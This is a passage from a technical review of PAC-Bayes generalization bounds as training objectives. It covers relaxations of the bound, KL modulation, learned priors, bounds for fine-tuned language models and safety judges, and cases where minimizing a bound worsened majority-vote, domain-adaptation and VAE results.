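The paper also answers two objections. To the objection that a partial guarantee still improves security, it agrees in principle but predicts that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. To the objection that certification is still a research subject for specialists who understand its limits, it replies that the people who decide whether to rely on a system are often not specialists. Both answers are predictions about how users will behave, and the paper presents no study of users who relied on certificates.

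## PAC-Bayes bounds as training objectives

Certificates against attack cover particular test images, but developers also need to know how often a network will err on new data. Training error alone is not a reliable guide, because a large network can memorize its training set. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network on randomly labelled images of digits. It erred on 0.7% of the training images and half of the test images. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") put an upper limit on the error on new data by combining the training error with a measure of how much the network has learned from the data.

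### Prior, posterior and the bound

The bound applies to a network with random weights. Each weight has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and the network draws new weights from these distributions for every prediction. The posterior, Q, is the set of distributions after training. The prior, Q₀, is a set that developers fix without using the data used to compute the bound. Unlike in Bayesian statistics, the posterior can be any distribution and doesn't have to be calculated from the prior.

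Let L̂ be the random network's average error on n training examples and L its error on new data, the true target. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound, in the form used by García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

kl(L̂‖L) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

- kl(L̂‖L) is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability L̂ and the other with probability L. It is zero when L = L̂ and grows as L rises above L̂.
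- KL(Q‖Q₀) measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior.
- log(2√n/δ) is the price of confidence. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.025 it is about 10, which adds less than 0.0002 to K.

The certificate is the largest L that satisfies the inequality. The bound holds for every posterior at once, so developers can search for the posterior with the lowest certificate without invalidating the bound. The bound assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new data.

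The KL term is a sum over all the weights. If a weight keeps its standard deviation and its mean moves by z prior standard deviations, it contributes z²/2. In a network with 838,000 weights and 60,000 training images, moving every weight by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a K of about 0.07. Moving every weight by a whole standard deviation gives about 7, and the certificate then bounds the error at only 99.9%, even if the network makes no training errors. A wider prior reduces the contribution of each move, but if the posterior is equally wide, the weights vary more and the network makes more mistakes.

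### Turning the bound into a loss

No simple formula gives the largest L, although a computer can find it numerically. To get a loss they can differentiate, developers usually replace kl with a simpler function that is never larger, which gives a looser bound with an explicit formula. The table shows three such relaxations for a training error of 0.05 and K = 0.1.

| Form | Upper limit on L | Value |
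|---|---|---|
| Exact | found numerically | 0.21 |
| Refined Tolstikhin-Seldin | L̂ + K + √(2L̂K) | 0.25 |
| Pinsker | L̂ + √(K/2) | 0.27 |
| Quadratic | (√(L̂ + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 0.29 |

For example, the Pinsker form gives 0.05 + √0.05, or about 0.27, and the refined Tolstikhin-Seldin form gives 0.05 + 0.1 + √0.01 = 0.25. Which form is tighter depends on the values. The quadratic form is tighter than the Pinsker form when the bound is below 0.25, as it often is for accurate networks.

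Training also needs a surrogate for the 0-1 error. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) uses the log-loss. The theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, so the paper treats any probability below 0.00001 as 0.00001 and divides the loss by its new maximum, 11.5. A bound on this scaled loss is not a bound on the error rate, because a wrong answer that gave the correct label a probability of 30% counts as a whole error but has a scaled loss of only 0.10.

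For this reason, they compute the certificate for the error rate separately, after training, using the exact form. They estimate L̂ from 150,000 networks drawn from the posterior and add a small allowance for sampling error. The certificate covers only the random network, not a majority vote among sampled networks or the mean network, which fixes every weight at the centre of its curve and is usually more accurate.

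### The first certificates for large networks

In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. They measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose noticeably, and used that distance to set the width of the weight's probability distribution. This method doesn't work for large networks, where changing one weight usually has almost no effect on the error.

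Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 55,000 MNIST images, then optimized the Pinsker form of the bound directly for another 200,000 gradient steps. They centred the prior on the random initial weights. A network with one hidden layer of 600 units had a test error of 1.8% after ordinary training. After they optimized the bound, the random network had a test error of 3.4% and a certificate of 16.1%. Its KL divergence from the prior was 5,144, which gives a K of about 0.094.

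The certificate was far above the true error; a bound computed from held-out images was only about 3%. But earlier methods had given no useful guarantee for networks with more weights than training examples. The certificate grew slowly with network size, reaching 22.3% at 2.4 million weights. It was above 100% when the labels were random, so it distinguished learning from memorizing.

Optimizing the bound raised the error on the training images too, from 0.1% to 2.8%. Wider curves lower the KL term but make the random network less accurate. Most of the added error probably came from this randomness, because the original weights stayed well within the region the posterior covered.

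### What the bound costs in accuracy

García-Pérez and colleagues trained networks from random priors to recognize all ten MNIST digits. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had trained an ordinary network with the same layout, two hidden layers of 600 units, and got a test error of 1.5%.

| Training objective | Certificate | Test error, random network | Test error, mean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic form (baseline) | 42.5% | 29.2% | 14.1% |
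| Refined Tolstikhin-Seldin form | 33.5% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Exact form | 35.6% | 19.7% | 11.0% |

With the baseline objective, even the mean network makes about nine times as many errors as the ordinary network. The two newer objectives improve both the certificate and the accuracy, but their advantage may depend on tuning. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the same quadratic form, layout and kind of prior, and reached a certificate of 31.6% and test errors of 9.2% and 5.6%. García-Pérez and colleagues adjusted the weight on the KL term, and the best MNIST certificate they report is 31.5%.

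CIFAR-10's photographs are much harder to classify. The best average certificate was 73.8%, for a four-layer network with fewer than 10,000 weights. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, while in experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, ordinary networks with 9 to 15 layers misclassified 14% to 19% of test images.

With a fifth layer, the quadratic and refined Tolstikhin-Seldin objectives left the posterior equal to the prior (a KL divergence of zero), so the network learned nothing and the certificate was above 90%. Training on the exact form avoided this collapse and gave a certificate of 75.6%. For larger models, García-Pérez and colleagues report only useless bounds and a KL divergence of zero.

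An optimizer might not leave the prior because the bound's penalty can grow faster than the training error falls. With 50,000 training images and a KL divergence of zero, the Pinsker form adds about 1 percentage point to the training error. At a KL divergence of 500 it adds about 7 points, so moving the posterior that far lowers the bound only if it cuts the training error by more than 6 points. Because of the square root, the penalty grows fastest at the start of the move, and a KL divergence of 50 is enough to add more than 1 point. If small changes to the weights barely improve accuracy, each gradient step leads back to the prior. Like the constant predictor in the three-model example, the untrained network has a small gap and a high error.

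García-Pérez and colleagues blame the KL term, which penalizes movement in every weight even though a network's behaviour may depend on relatively few combinations of its weights. This mismatch grows with depth.

### Why practitioners shrink the KL term

At each training step, the gradient of the bound is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training loss and K. García-Pérez and colleagues point out that a relaxation gives a good certificate if its gradient has nearly the same direction as the exact bound's, even if its value is far from the exact bound's. The direction depends on the weight on K relative to the weight on the training loss.

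In the example with L̂ = 0.05 and K = 0.1, the gradient of the exact bound gives K 0.63 times as much weight as the training error. This ratio is 0.75 for the refined Tolstikhin-Seldin form, 1.12 for the Pinsker form and 1.21 for the quadratic form. The Pinsker form's value is only about 2 points higher than the refined Tolstikhin-Seldin form's, but its ratio is much further from that of the exact bound. Training on the Pinsker or quadratic form therefore pushes the posterior towards the prior nearly twice as hard as training on the exact bound.

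Multiplying the KL term in the quadratic form by about 0.52 would restore the exact direction at this point. Practitioners had long used such a factor, a practice called KL attenuation, but usually chose it by trial and error. The correct factor changes during training, but García-Pérez and colleagues argue that one well-chosen factor is enough to reach any good minimum. On MNIST, all three objectives reached 31.5% once each had its own factor. They call the method KL modulation rather than attenuation because the best factor can also be above 1.

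The surrogate loss also distorts the direction of optimization. In the MNIST runs, the error rate was about 3.5 times the scaled log-loss, so the training objective gave too little weight to each avoided mistake. Correcting for this lowered the certificate from 42.5% to 34.5% for the quadratic form and from 35.6% to 32.5% for the exact form.

It is less clear why the refined Tolstikhin-Seldin form beat the exact form before this correction. García-Pérez and colleagues say the refined form gives K too little weight, which happens to offset the distortion. But at the final training loss and K they report for the refined form, their formulas give K a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the exact form.

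Many practitioners shrink the KL term further than any of these corrections justify, because they care more about accuracy than a low certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured the effect on a convolutional network for MNIST with a random prior. Bayes by Backprop, an earlier method, minimizes the training loss plus a fixed multiple of KL/n.

| Training objective | KL/n | Test error, random network | Test error, mean network | Certificate |
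|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic form, full KL term | 0.10 | 5.1% | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| Quadratic form, KL term almost removed | 0.22 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 28.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop, KL term × 0.1 | 0.39 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 36.5% |
| Bayes by Backprop, KL term almost removed | 0.64 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 49.7% |
| Ordinary training | – | – | 0.9% | – |

Each row with a certificate has lower errors but a worse certificate than the row above it. The certificate always includes the full KL divergence, whatever factor training applied to it, so it is valid in every row. A developer who picks the network with the best certificate here gets a mean network with almost three times the error of an ordinary network.

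### Priors learned from part of the data

The prior only has to be independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound, so developers can train the prior on one part of the data, train the posterior on all of it, and compute the certificate on the examples not used for the prior. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains that the formula stays the same, except that n becomes the number of those remaining examples and L̂ the error on them. It also notes that such priors can give much tighter bounds, because the posterior needs to move little from its starting point.

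On MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues lowered the certificate of their fully connected network from 31.6% to 2.8%, and the random network's error from 9.2% to 2.0%, by learning the prior from half the data. But the network at the centre of that prior already had an error of 2.0%, so optimizing the bound added almost nothing to its accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, they learned priors from 50% or 70% of the data. The next table gives the results for a 15-layer network with a prior learned from 70% of the data. The lambda form is another relaxation of the same bound, with an extra parameter that is adjusted during training.

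| Training objective | KL/n | Certificate | Test error, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker form | 0.0003 | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| Quadratic form | 0.0028 | 18.1% | 14.6% |
| Lambda form | 0.0133 | 21.2% | 14.4% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.4795 | 55.7% | 14.1% |

Ranking by certificate gives the exact reverse of ranking by test error. The same reversal occurs in all six combinations of network depth and prior tested on CIFAR-10. Test errors differ by at most 0.6 points here, but by up to 3.4 points for the 9-layer network with a prior learned from half the data.

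In another experiment, they trained more than 600 networks on a tenth of the MNIST data, all with the quadratic form and learned priors but with different settings. Networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors. The certificate therefore ranked networks with the same objective well, but not networks whose objectives weighted the KL term differently. If the KL divergence stays close to zero, as it usually did with the quadratic form and learned priors, the certificate mostly reflects the error on data not used to learn the prior, as a held-out test would.

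García-Pérez and colleagues set learned priors aside for this reason. They argue that on tasks like CIFAR-10 the method becomes an ordinary split into training and test data, with extra complexity. The first row of the table supports their argument. The posterior stayed close to the prior, and the network at the centre of the prior had a test error of 14.9%. If that network also misclassified 14.9% of the 15,000 images kept for the certificate, a standard test-set bound would be about 16%, slightly better than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.7%. The test-set bound would also apply to a single fixed network, without random weights.

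Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, defend learned priors on different grounds. They accept that developers who only want the tightest bound should train on most of the data and hold out a small part for testing. But they argue that a test-set bound only certifies that a network generalizes, while a PAC-Bayes bound can link generalization to a property of the training method, such as how well its final weights can be predicted from part of the data.

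They also prove that a learned prior is sometimes essential. They consider a linear classifier trained on 100 noisy examples, the earliest of which influence its weights most. With the form of bound they study, no fixed prior gives an expected bound below 100%, even if it is chosen with knowledge of the true data distribution. A prior based on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 15%.

Their experiments show the limits of this defence. When they minimized the bound on CIFAR-10, the random network's error kept falling as they trained the prior on more of the data, up to around 90%. The best random network had an error of about 20% and a certificate of about 23%, compared with an error of 16% for ordinary training. With a prior trained on 90% of the data, the KL term describes only the last short movement of the weights, and most of what needs explaining happened while training the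 prior. They also found that training a network for longer before computing the bound made the bound looser, because the extra training moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

Researchers disagree about how much PAC-Bayes theory can eventually explain. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) supports the view that the theory can explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. García-Pérez and colleagues think this is very unlikely with the current theory, because the bounds perform so badly on deeper networks.

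The practical case for learned priors is strongest when data are scarce. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) compared PAC-Bayes certificates with test-set bounds on four datasets while removing increasing amounts of data. With 92 examples left in one dataset and 75 in another, the test-set bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% and 50%, respectively.

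Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison divided the data. The test-set method held out 10%, or about nine examples in the larger of the two reduced datasets. A network that got all nine right would still have a bound of about 31%. The PAC-Bayes method evaluated its certificate on 20% to 50% of the data, though the paper reports similar results when 20% was held out for testing. It also cites a contrary result by Foong and colleagues, who found that PAC-Bayes bounds could at best match test-set bounds. That study used artificial data with one-dimensional inputs and trained its learning algorithms to produce low bounds.

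### Bounds for language models

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the failure of standard bounds for large language models largely to their billions of weights. It instead bounds the error of choosing a prompt while the weights stay fixed. Other researchers keep the pretrained model fixed and bound only the effect of a small update to it. They compute these bounds after training rather than using them as the training objective.

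The update needs no random weights if the prior depends on description length. Suppose developers fix a way to encode every possible update as a string of bits, and give an update of length L a prior probability of about 2^(−L). The KL divergence for a single finished model is then about 0.69 per bit of the encoded update, plus a small overhead. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to obtain the first informative bounds for large language models, which concern next-token prediction.

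In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply PAC-Bayes bounds to safety judges, models that decide whether another model's output is safe. They fine-tuned five existing judges on four datasets in the ordinary way, then rounded and compressed the updates. On the largest dataset, updates made with LoRA, the standard method for small updates, still took 0.8 to 28 million bits to describe. All of LoRA's certificates were useless, even with about 300,000 examples.

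The paper's own method, LoRA-GT, can train as little as one number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, describing these numbers takes 80 bits, with two bits for each number and 16 for a single shared scale. A similar method that stores a separate 16-bit scale for each layer takes 576 bits. On the smallest dataset, which has 792 examples, a judge with no training errors would have a certified upper bound on its error rate of about 8% with the shorter description and 41% with the longer one.

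LoRA-GT had the lowest certificate in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and loss. On the largest dataset, its certificates were between 16.9% and 22.6%, but its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's. Most of this increase came from restricting the update, not from rounding it. Training never minimized the bound, but a developer who picks the method with the best certificate still gives up accuracy for a smaller gap between certificate and test error.

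More compression does not always lower the certificate. With LoRA-GT, two bits per number gave the lowest average certificates on the two small datasets, while four bits did better on the two large ones. With many examples, each bit adds little to K, so the extra errors from coarse rounding raise the certificate more than the shorter description lowers it.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extends the method to models trained by trial and error on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Its bound is a lower limit on accuracy. With 10,000 training problems and many sampled answers to each, the guaranteed accuracy is about 6 percentage points below the measured accuracy for an update of 100 bits, and about 59 points below it for an update of 10,000 bits.

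The bound's penalty depends only on the final update, not on how training found it. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a large update without regard to the bound, train a much smaller one to imitate it, and then round the result. On average, the small update was 14,796 times more compressible than the large one. It kept 84% to 97% of the performance of standard LoRA training, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy. Training the small update directly by trial and error gave lower rewards and looser bounds.

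These guarantees apply only while conditions stay the same. A judge's certificate assumes that the monitored model, its system prompt and the mix of user requests don't change after certification. Lamb and colleagues say that developers must recompute the certificate if any of these changes. For a new distribution of problems, Zhu and colleagues use a fresh labelled sample. Because the model was chosen without that sample, the bound needs no penalty for description length and becomes an ordinary test-set bound.

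## Cases where lowering the bound raised the error

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of a classifier drawn at random from a collection. Developers usually let the classifiers vote instead, because voting cancels many individual mistakes. The simplest bound on the vote's error is twice the bound for a random draw, and choosing voting weights to minimize this bound can make the vote much less accurate. Similar failures occur when developers adapt a classifier to new data or train models with hidden variables.

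### Majority votes

Suppose that each classifier has a weight, that the weights add up to 1, and that the label with the most weight behind it wins. Let w be the total weight of the classifiers that get a particular input wrong. The vote can err only if w is at least one half, and then 2w is at least 1. So 2w is never below the vote's 0-1 loss, and averaging over inputs gives the first-order bound:

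error of the vote ≤ 2 × weighted average error of the classifiers.

Suppose three classifiers have error rates of 30%, 30% and 25%, and no two err on the same input. If they vote with equal weights, the vote never errs, because the other two always outvote the one that errs. The weighted average of their error rates is 28.3%, and the bound is twice that, 56.7%. Minimizing the bound puts all the weight on the most accurate classifier. This lowers the bound to 50% but raises the vote's error from 0% to 25%.

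The bound fell by 6.7 points while the error rose by 25, so the gap between them shrank by 31.7 points. The gap was large at equal weights because the bound ignores whether the classifiers err on the same inputs. Minimizing the bound removed that part of the gap by removing the cancellation of errors that had made the vote accurate.

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in random forests in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Each sample leaves out about a third of the examples, which can be used to estimate that tree's error. The researchers trained 100 trees on each of 17 data sets, chose the weight of each tree's vote by minimizing a bound, and measured the error on separate test data. The table gives averages over 50 runs for six of the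 data sets. Its last column uses a second-order bound, which also accounts for errors the trees share.

| Data set | Equal weights | First-order bound | Second-order bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.1% | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.8% | 20.7% | 11.9% |
| Letter | 3.6% | 15.0% | 3.8% |
| Connect-4 | 17.1% | 28.1% | 17.1% |
| Phishing | 2.9% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Sensorless | 0.13% | 1.30% | 0.12% |

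Minimizing the first-order bound raised the test error on 16 of the 17 data sets. On the remaining data set, Mushroom, the error was zero with every weighting.

Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*. On MNIST, the average error of a tree fell from 18.7% with equal weights to 17.6%, and the bound fell from 39.6% to 38.0%. But the chance that two trees drawn at random according to their weights both misclassify an image rose from 7.7% to 12.9%. The optimizer had lowered the average error by moving nearly all the weight to a few trees, and the vote's error rose by 13 percentage points.

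The KL term in the PAC-Bayes bound does little to prevent this. With 100 trees and a prior that weights them equally, the KL divergence can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6. About 20,000 validation images are available for each MNIST tree, so even the maximum divergence adds only about 0.3 points to the limit on the average error.

The harm depends on how much the trees differ. In the earlier *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin, 2018), every tree could consider all features at each split, which made the trees stronger and more alike. Minimizing the first-order bound raised the error on four of seven data sets, by at most 1.8 points, and lowered it on one. The harm was probably limited because similar trees share more errors, so the vote was cancelling fewer of them to begin with.

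### Counting shared errors

The second-order bound replaces 2w with 4w², which is also at least 1 whenever w is at least one half. The average of w² over inputs is the probability that two classifiers, drawn independently by weight, both err on the same input. Masegosa and colleagues call this the tandem loss, and the bound is

error of the vote ≤ 4 × tandem loss.

In the example with three classifiers, no two classifiers err together, so the tandem loss comes only from drawing the same classifier twice. The bound is 37.8% with equal weights and 100% with all the weight on the best classifier. It is lowest, at 37.5%, with weights of 31.25%, 31.25% and 37.5%. The vote still never errs at these weights, because no classifier holds half the total.

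With two labels, the tandem loss equals the average error minus half the rate at which two randomly drawn classifiers disagree. If two collections have the same average error, the bound is therefore lower for the one whose classifiers disagree more. Developers can estimate disagreement from unlabelled data, but this helps only when they have far more unlabelled than labelled examples.

In the forests, minimizing the second-order bound raised the test error on 11 of the 17 data sets, by at most half a point, and lowered it on five. This removed most of the harm, but the forests did not perform much better than they did with equal weights.

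The second-order bound isn't generally tighter than the first-order bound. If all classifiers make the same mistakes, it is twice as high. It is also harder to estimate, because it needs examples that both trees in a pair left out of training, which are about a ninth of the data. With equal weights, it was tighter on only five of the 17 data sets.

Developers who choose weights by comparing certificates can choose the less accurate ones. In the random-forest experiments of Wu and colleagues, the first-order weights had a better (lower) certificate than the second-order weights on 14 of 16 data sets, but their vote was less accurate on 15. On Fashion-MNIST, the first-order weights had a certificate of 48.1% and a test error of 21.2%, while the second-order weights had a certificate of 54.4% and a test error of 11.9%.

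Wu and colleagues also derived new second-order bounds that replace w² with the squared distance of w from an adjustable number μ. Setting μ to zero gives the tandem bound. At the best μ, the new form is as tight as the C-bound, an older second-order bound that is hard to estimate and minimize because its denominator contains estimated quantities. One of the new bounds was looser than the tandem bound on all 16 data sets, yet minimizing it gave an equal or lower test error on 15 of them.

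Minimizing the first-order bound is less harmful when some members are much worse than others. Wu and colleagues combined seven classifiers of different types, including logistic regression, a decision tree and three nearest-neighbour methods. Minimizing the first-order bound gave almost the same results as using the best single classifier, lowering the test error on ten of 17 data sets and raising it on seven. On Sensorless, the error fell from 18.2% with equal weights to 2.1%. Minimizing the tandem bound lowered the error on 15 data sets and raised it on one, by 0.03 points.

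Restricting the weights can also prevent the harm. Lorenzen and colleagues tested a form of the C-bound that can move weight only between a tree and a copy that gives the opposite answers. The trees were much better than their opposites, so optimization left the weights nearly equal, and the test error matched that of equal votes on six of seven data sets.

### Adapting a classifier to new data

In unsupervised domain adaptation, developers have labelled examples from one source, such as handwritten digits, and only unlabelled examples from the target domain where they want to use the classifier, such as photographed house numbers. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the standard bound on the target error in 2007. For a classifier h, let h* be the available classifier with the lowest sum of source and target errors, and let λ be that sum, the best joint error. The distance between the domains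 is the largest difference between how often any two classifiers disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The bound follows in three steps:

1. On the target, h can err only where it disagrees with h* or where h* errs. The target error of h is therefore at most their rate of disagreement there plus the target error of h*.
2. By the definition of the distance, h and h* disagree on the target at most as often as on the source, plus the distance.
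3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them errs, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Putting these together gives

target error ≤ source error + distance between domains + λ.

With finite samples, the bound also needs an allowance for sampling error. Developers can use labelled data to estimate the source error and unlabelled data to estimate the distance, but estimating λ requires target labels. Many methods therefore minimize only the source error and the distance. Domain-adversarial training (DANN), for example, uses one network to turn inputs into features and another to predict which domain the features came from. It trains the feature network to make this prediction as hard as possible while keeping the source error low.

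This would be safe if λ stayed fixed. But the classifier now works on features instead of the original inputs, so λ depends on the features, and changing them to reduce the distance can raise λ.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a one-dimensional example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are labeled 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are labeled 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either domain, so λ is zero.

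If the feature network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains become uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so their inputs are identically distributed. But source inputs have the label 1 in the upper half of that range, while target inputs have it in the lower half. Any label a classifier assigns to a point is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its error rates on the two domains always add up to 100%.

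The next table shows the terms of the bound for classifiers that answer 1 on a single interval and make no source errors.

| Features | Source error | Distance | λ | Full bound | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 50% |
| Aligned | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full bound is the same in both rows, but the part that developers can compute falls from 100% to zero. Without alignment, a classifier with no source errors would have misclassified at most half the target inputs.

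### When alignment must cause errors

Unequal label proportions can cause the same problem. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier outputs 1 equally often in both. Suppose half the source inputs and 90% of the target inputs have the label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 half the time misclassifies at least 40% of target inputs, and outputting 1 more often raises the source error rate by at least as much as it can lower the target error rate. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 40%.

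Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower limit on the joint error that also applies when the alignment is only partial. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. In this example the limit is only about 7%, and they acknowledge that it is not always the tightest. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) extends the analysis and calls methods that align features and minimize source error fundamentally flawed when label proportions differ. It proposes matching features within each class instead of overall.

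To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer digit classifiers between MNIST, USPS (digits from postal mail) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), whose label proportions differ. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. When they made the label proportions more unequal by removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST before transferring to USPS, the decline became stronger.

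This supports their explanation, although overfitting to the source data could also have contributed to the original declines. The declines are measured from the peak, so they show that continued optimization did harm, but not that adaptation was worse than no adaptation. Developers would want to stop at the peak, but they can't locate it without target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Ranganath and Sontag, 2019) likewise warns that aligning features can introduce an unobservable error, and argues that successful adaptation often depends entirely on the right assumptions about quantities nobody can observe.

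Zhao and colleagues also propose a different upper bound, which replaces λ with the rate at which the two domains' labelling rules disagree. If the rules agree on the features, this term is zero, and matching the domains while keeping the source error low is enough to keep the target error low. In the aligned example, the rules disagree everywhere, so the term is 100%. The new bound makes the danger explicit, but computing the term still requires the target labels.

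### Models that ignore their hidden variables

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to generate data such as images. It draws a set of hidden numbers, called the latent variable z, and a decoder network turns z into a probability distribution over images. Ideally, z captures something useful about the image, such as which digit it shows. During training, an encoder network estimates the z behind each image.

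As in variational EM, the target is the negative log-likelihood, and developers minimize an upper bound on it, the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The gap between the bound and the target is again a KL divergence, now between the encoder's distribution over z for an image and the distribution over z that the decoder implies for that image.

If the decoder ignores z, an image carries no information about z. The correct guess about z is then the distribution from which the model draws it, which the encoder can usually match exactly, so the gap is zero. If the decoder uses z, the correct guess can have a complicated shape that a simple encoder cannot reproduce. Suppose a model that uses z has a negative log-likelihood of 80 and a gap of 3, and one that ignores z has a negative log-likelihood of 82 and a gap of zero. Their bounds are 83 and 82, so minimizing the bound selects the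 model that ignores z, although it fits the data less well.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, write the bound as D + R. The distortion, D, measures how poorly the decoder predicts an image from z. The rate, R, is the average KL divergence from the encoder's guess to the distribution from which the model draws z. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) splits the rate further into two parts:

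- the mutual information between z and the image, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other
- the mismatch between the encoder's overall distribution of z and the one from which the model draws z.

Every unit of information in z therefore raises R by one unit, so the bound rises unless D falls by at least as much. A powerful decoder can predict each pixel from the pixels before it, so z may improve its predictions only slightly. *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) concludes that maximizing the ELBO encourages z to be independent of the data.

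With arbitrarily powerful encoders and decoders, the lowest achievable D + R equals the entropy of the data, however the total is split between the two terms. If the entropy is 3, a model with D = 3 and R = 0, whose z contains nothing about the image, has the same bound as one with D = 1 and R = 2.

Alemi and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data generated from a hidden variable with two values, one of which occurred 70% of the time. The observations contained 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A VAE trained on the ELBO reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats, so z carried virtually no information about the data. Training from dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same result.

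The model in this experiment fitted the data as well as possible, so the negative log-likelihood did not get worse. The representation became less useful, but neither the bound nor the exact likelihood measures that. Even a perfectly tight bound would therefore not have favored models that use z. The likelihood was the wrong specification for developers who wanted a useful representation. But the gap between the bound and the exact negative log-likelihood may still explain why training produced a model that ignores z when others fitted equally well, because any imperfection in the encoder raises the bound only for models that use z.

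To fix this, Alemi and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the rate R and a chosen target. With a target of 0.5 nats, the same model reached a rate of 0.4999 nats and still reproduced the data. Its values of z formed two clusters, holding about 70% and 30% of the probability, as in the process that generated the data.

According to Alemi and colleagues, giving R less weight, a common alternative, would not have been enough here, because their model was flexible enough to fit the data while ignoring z. The target-rate method, however, requires choosing a rate, and the experiment used the correct amount of information, which developers rarely know. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that training meets the chosen rate, as *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* points out. Because R includes the mismatch, a given rate sets only an upper limit on the information in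 z, though minimizing distortion at that rate encourages the model to use the rate for information rather than mismatch. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* avoids relying on R by adding a type of noise for which the mutual information has an exact formula.

### Tighter bounds with a weaker training signal

One way to reduce the gap is to draw several values of z from the encoder for each image. *On Signal-to-Noise Ratio Issues in Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives the resulting importance-weighted bound on the log-likelihood:

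average of log[(r₁ + … + r_K)/K] ≤ log-likelihood.

Each r is the model's joint probability of the image and one drawn z, divided by the encoder's probability of that z. The average of r is the true likelihood. With K = 1 the bound is the ordinary ELBO, and as K grows it approaches the log-likelihood. For example, if r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the log-likelihood is log 1 = 0. The bound is −0.144 with one draw and −0.072 with two, so the second draw halves the gap.

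A tighter bound can make the encoder harder to train. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth et al., 2018) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of the encoder's gradient falls in proportion to 1/√K when K, the number of draws, is large. This ratio is the size of the gradient's average divided by its standard deviation, and going from 100 draws to 10,000 would make it ten times smaller.

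This happens because a tighter bound depends less on the encoder. As the number of draws grows, the useful part of the encoder's gradient shrinks faster than the random part. With unlimited draws, the bound equals the log-likelihood for almost any encoder, so the gradient gives no direction for improving the encoder. As with the tight relaxations in certified training, the bound is better but harder to optimize.

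Later work strengthened the signal while keeping the tighter bound. *Optimal Variance Control of the Score Function Gradient Estimator* (Liévin, Dittadi and colleagues, 2020) uses a different gradient estimator and subtracts a quantity chosen to cancel much of the noise. It proves that the signal-to-noise ratio can then grow in proportion to √K. *Learning with Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (2024) analyses a family of bounds with an adjustable parameter α, which trades bias against noise in the gradient. The analysis helps explain why tuning α had improved results in earlier experiments.

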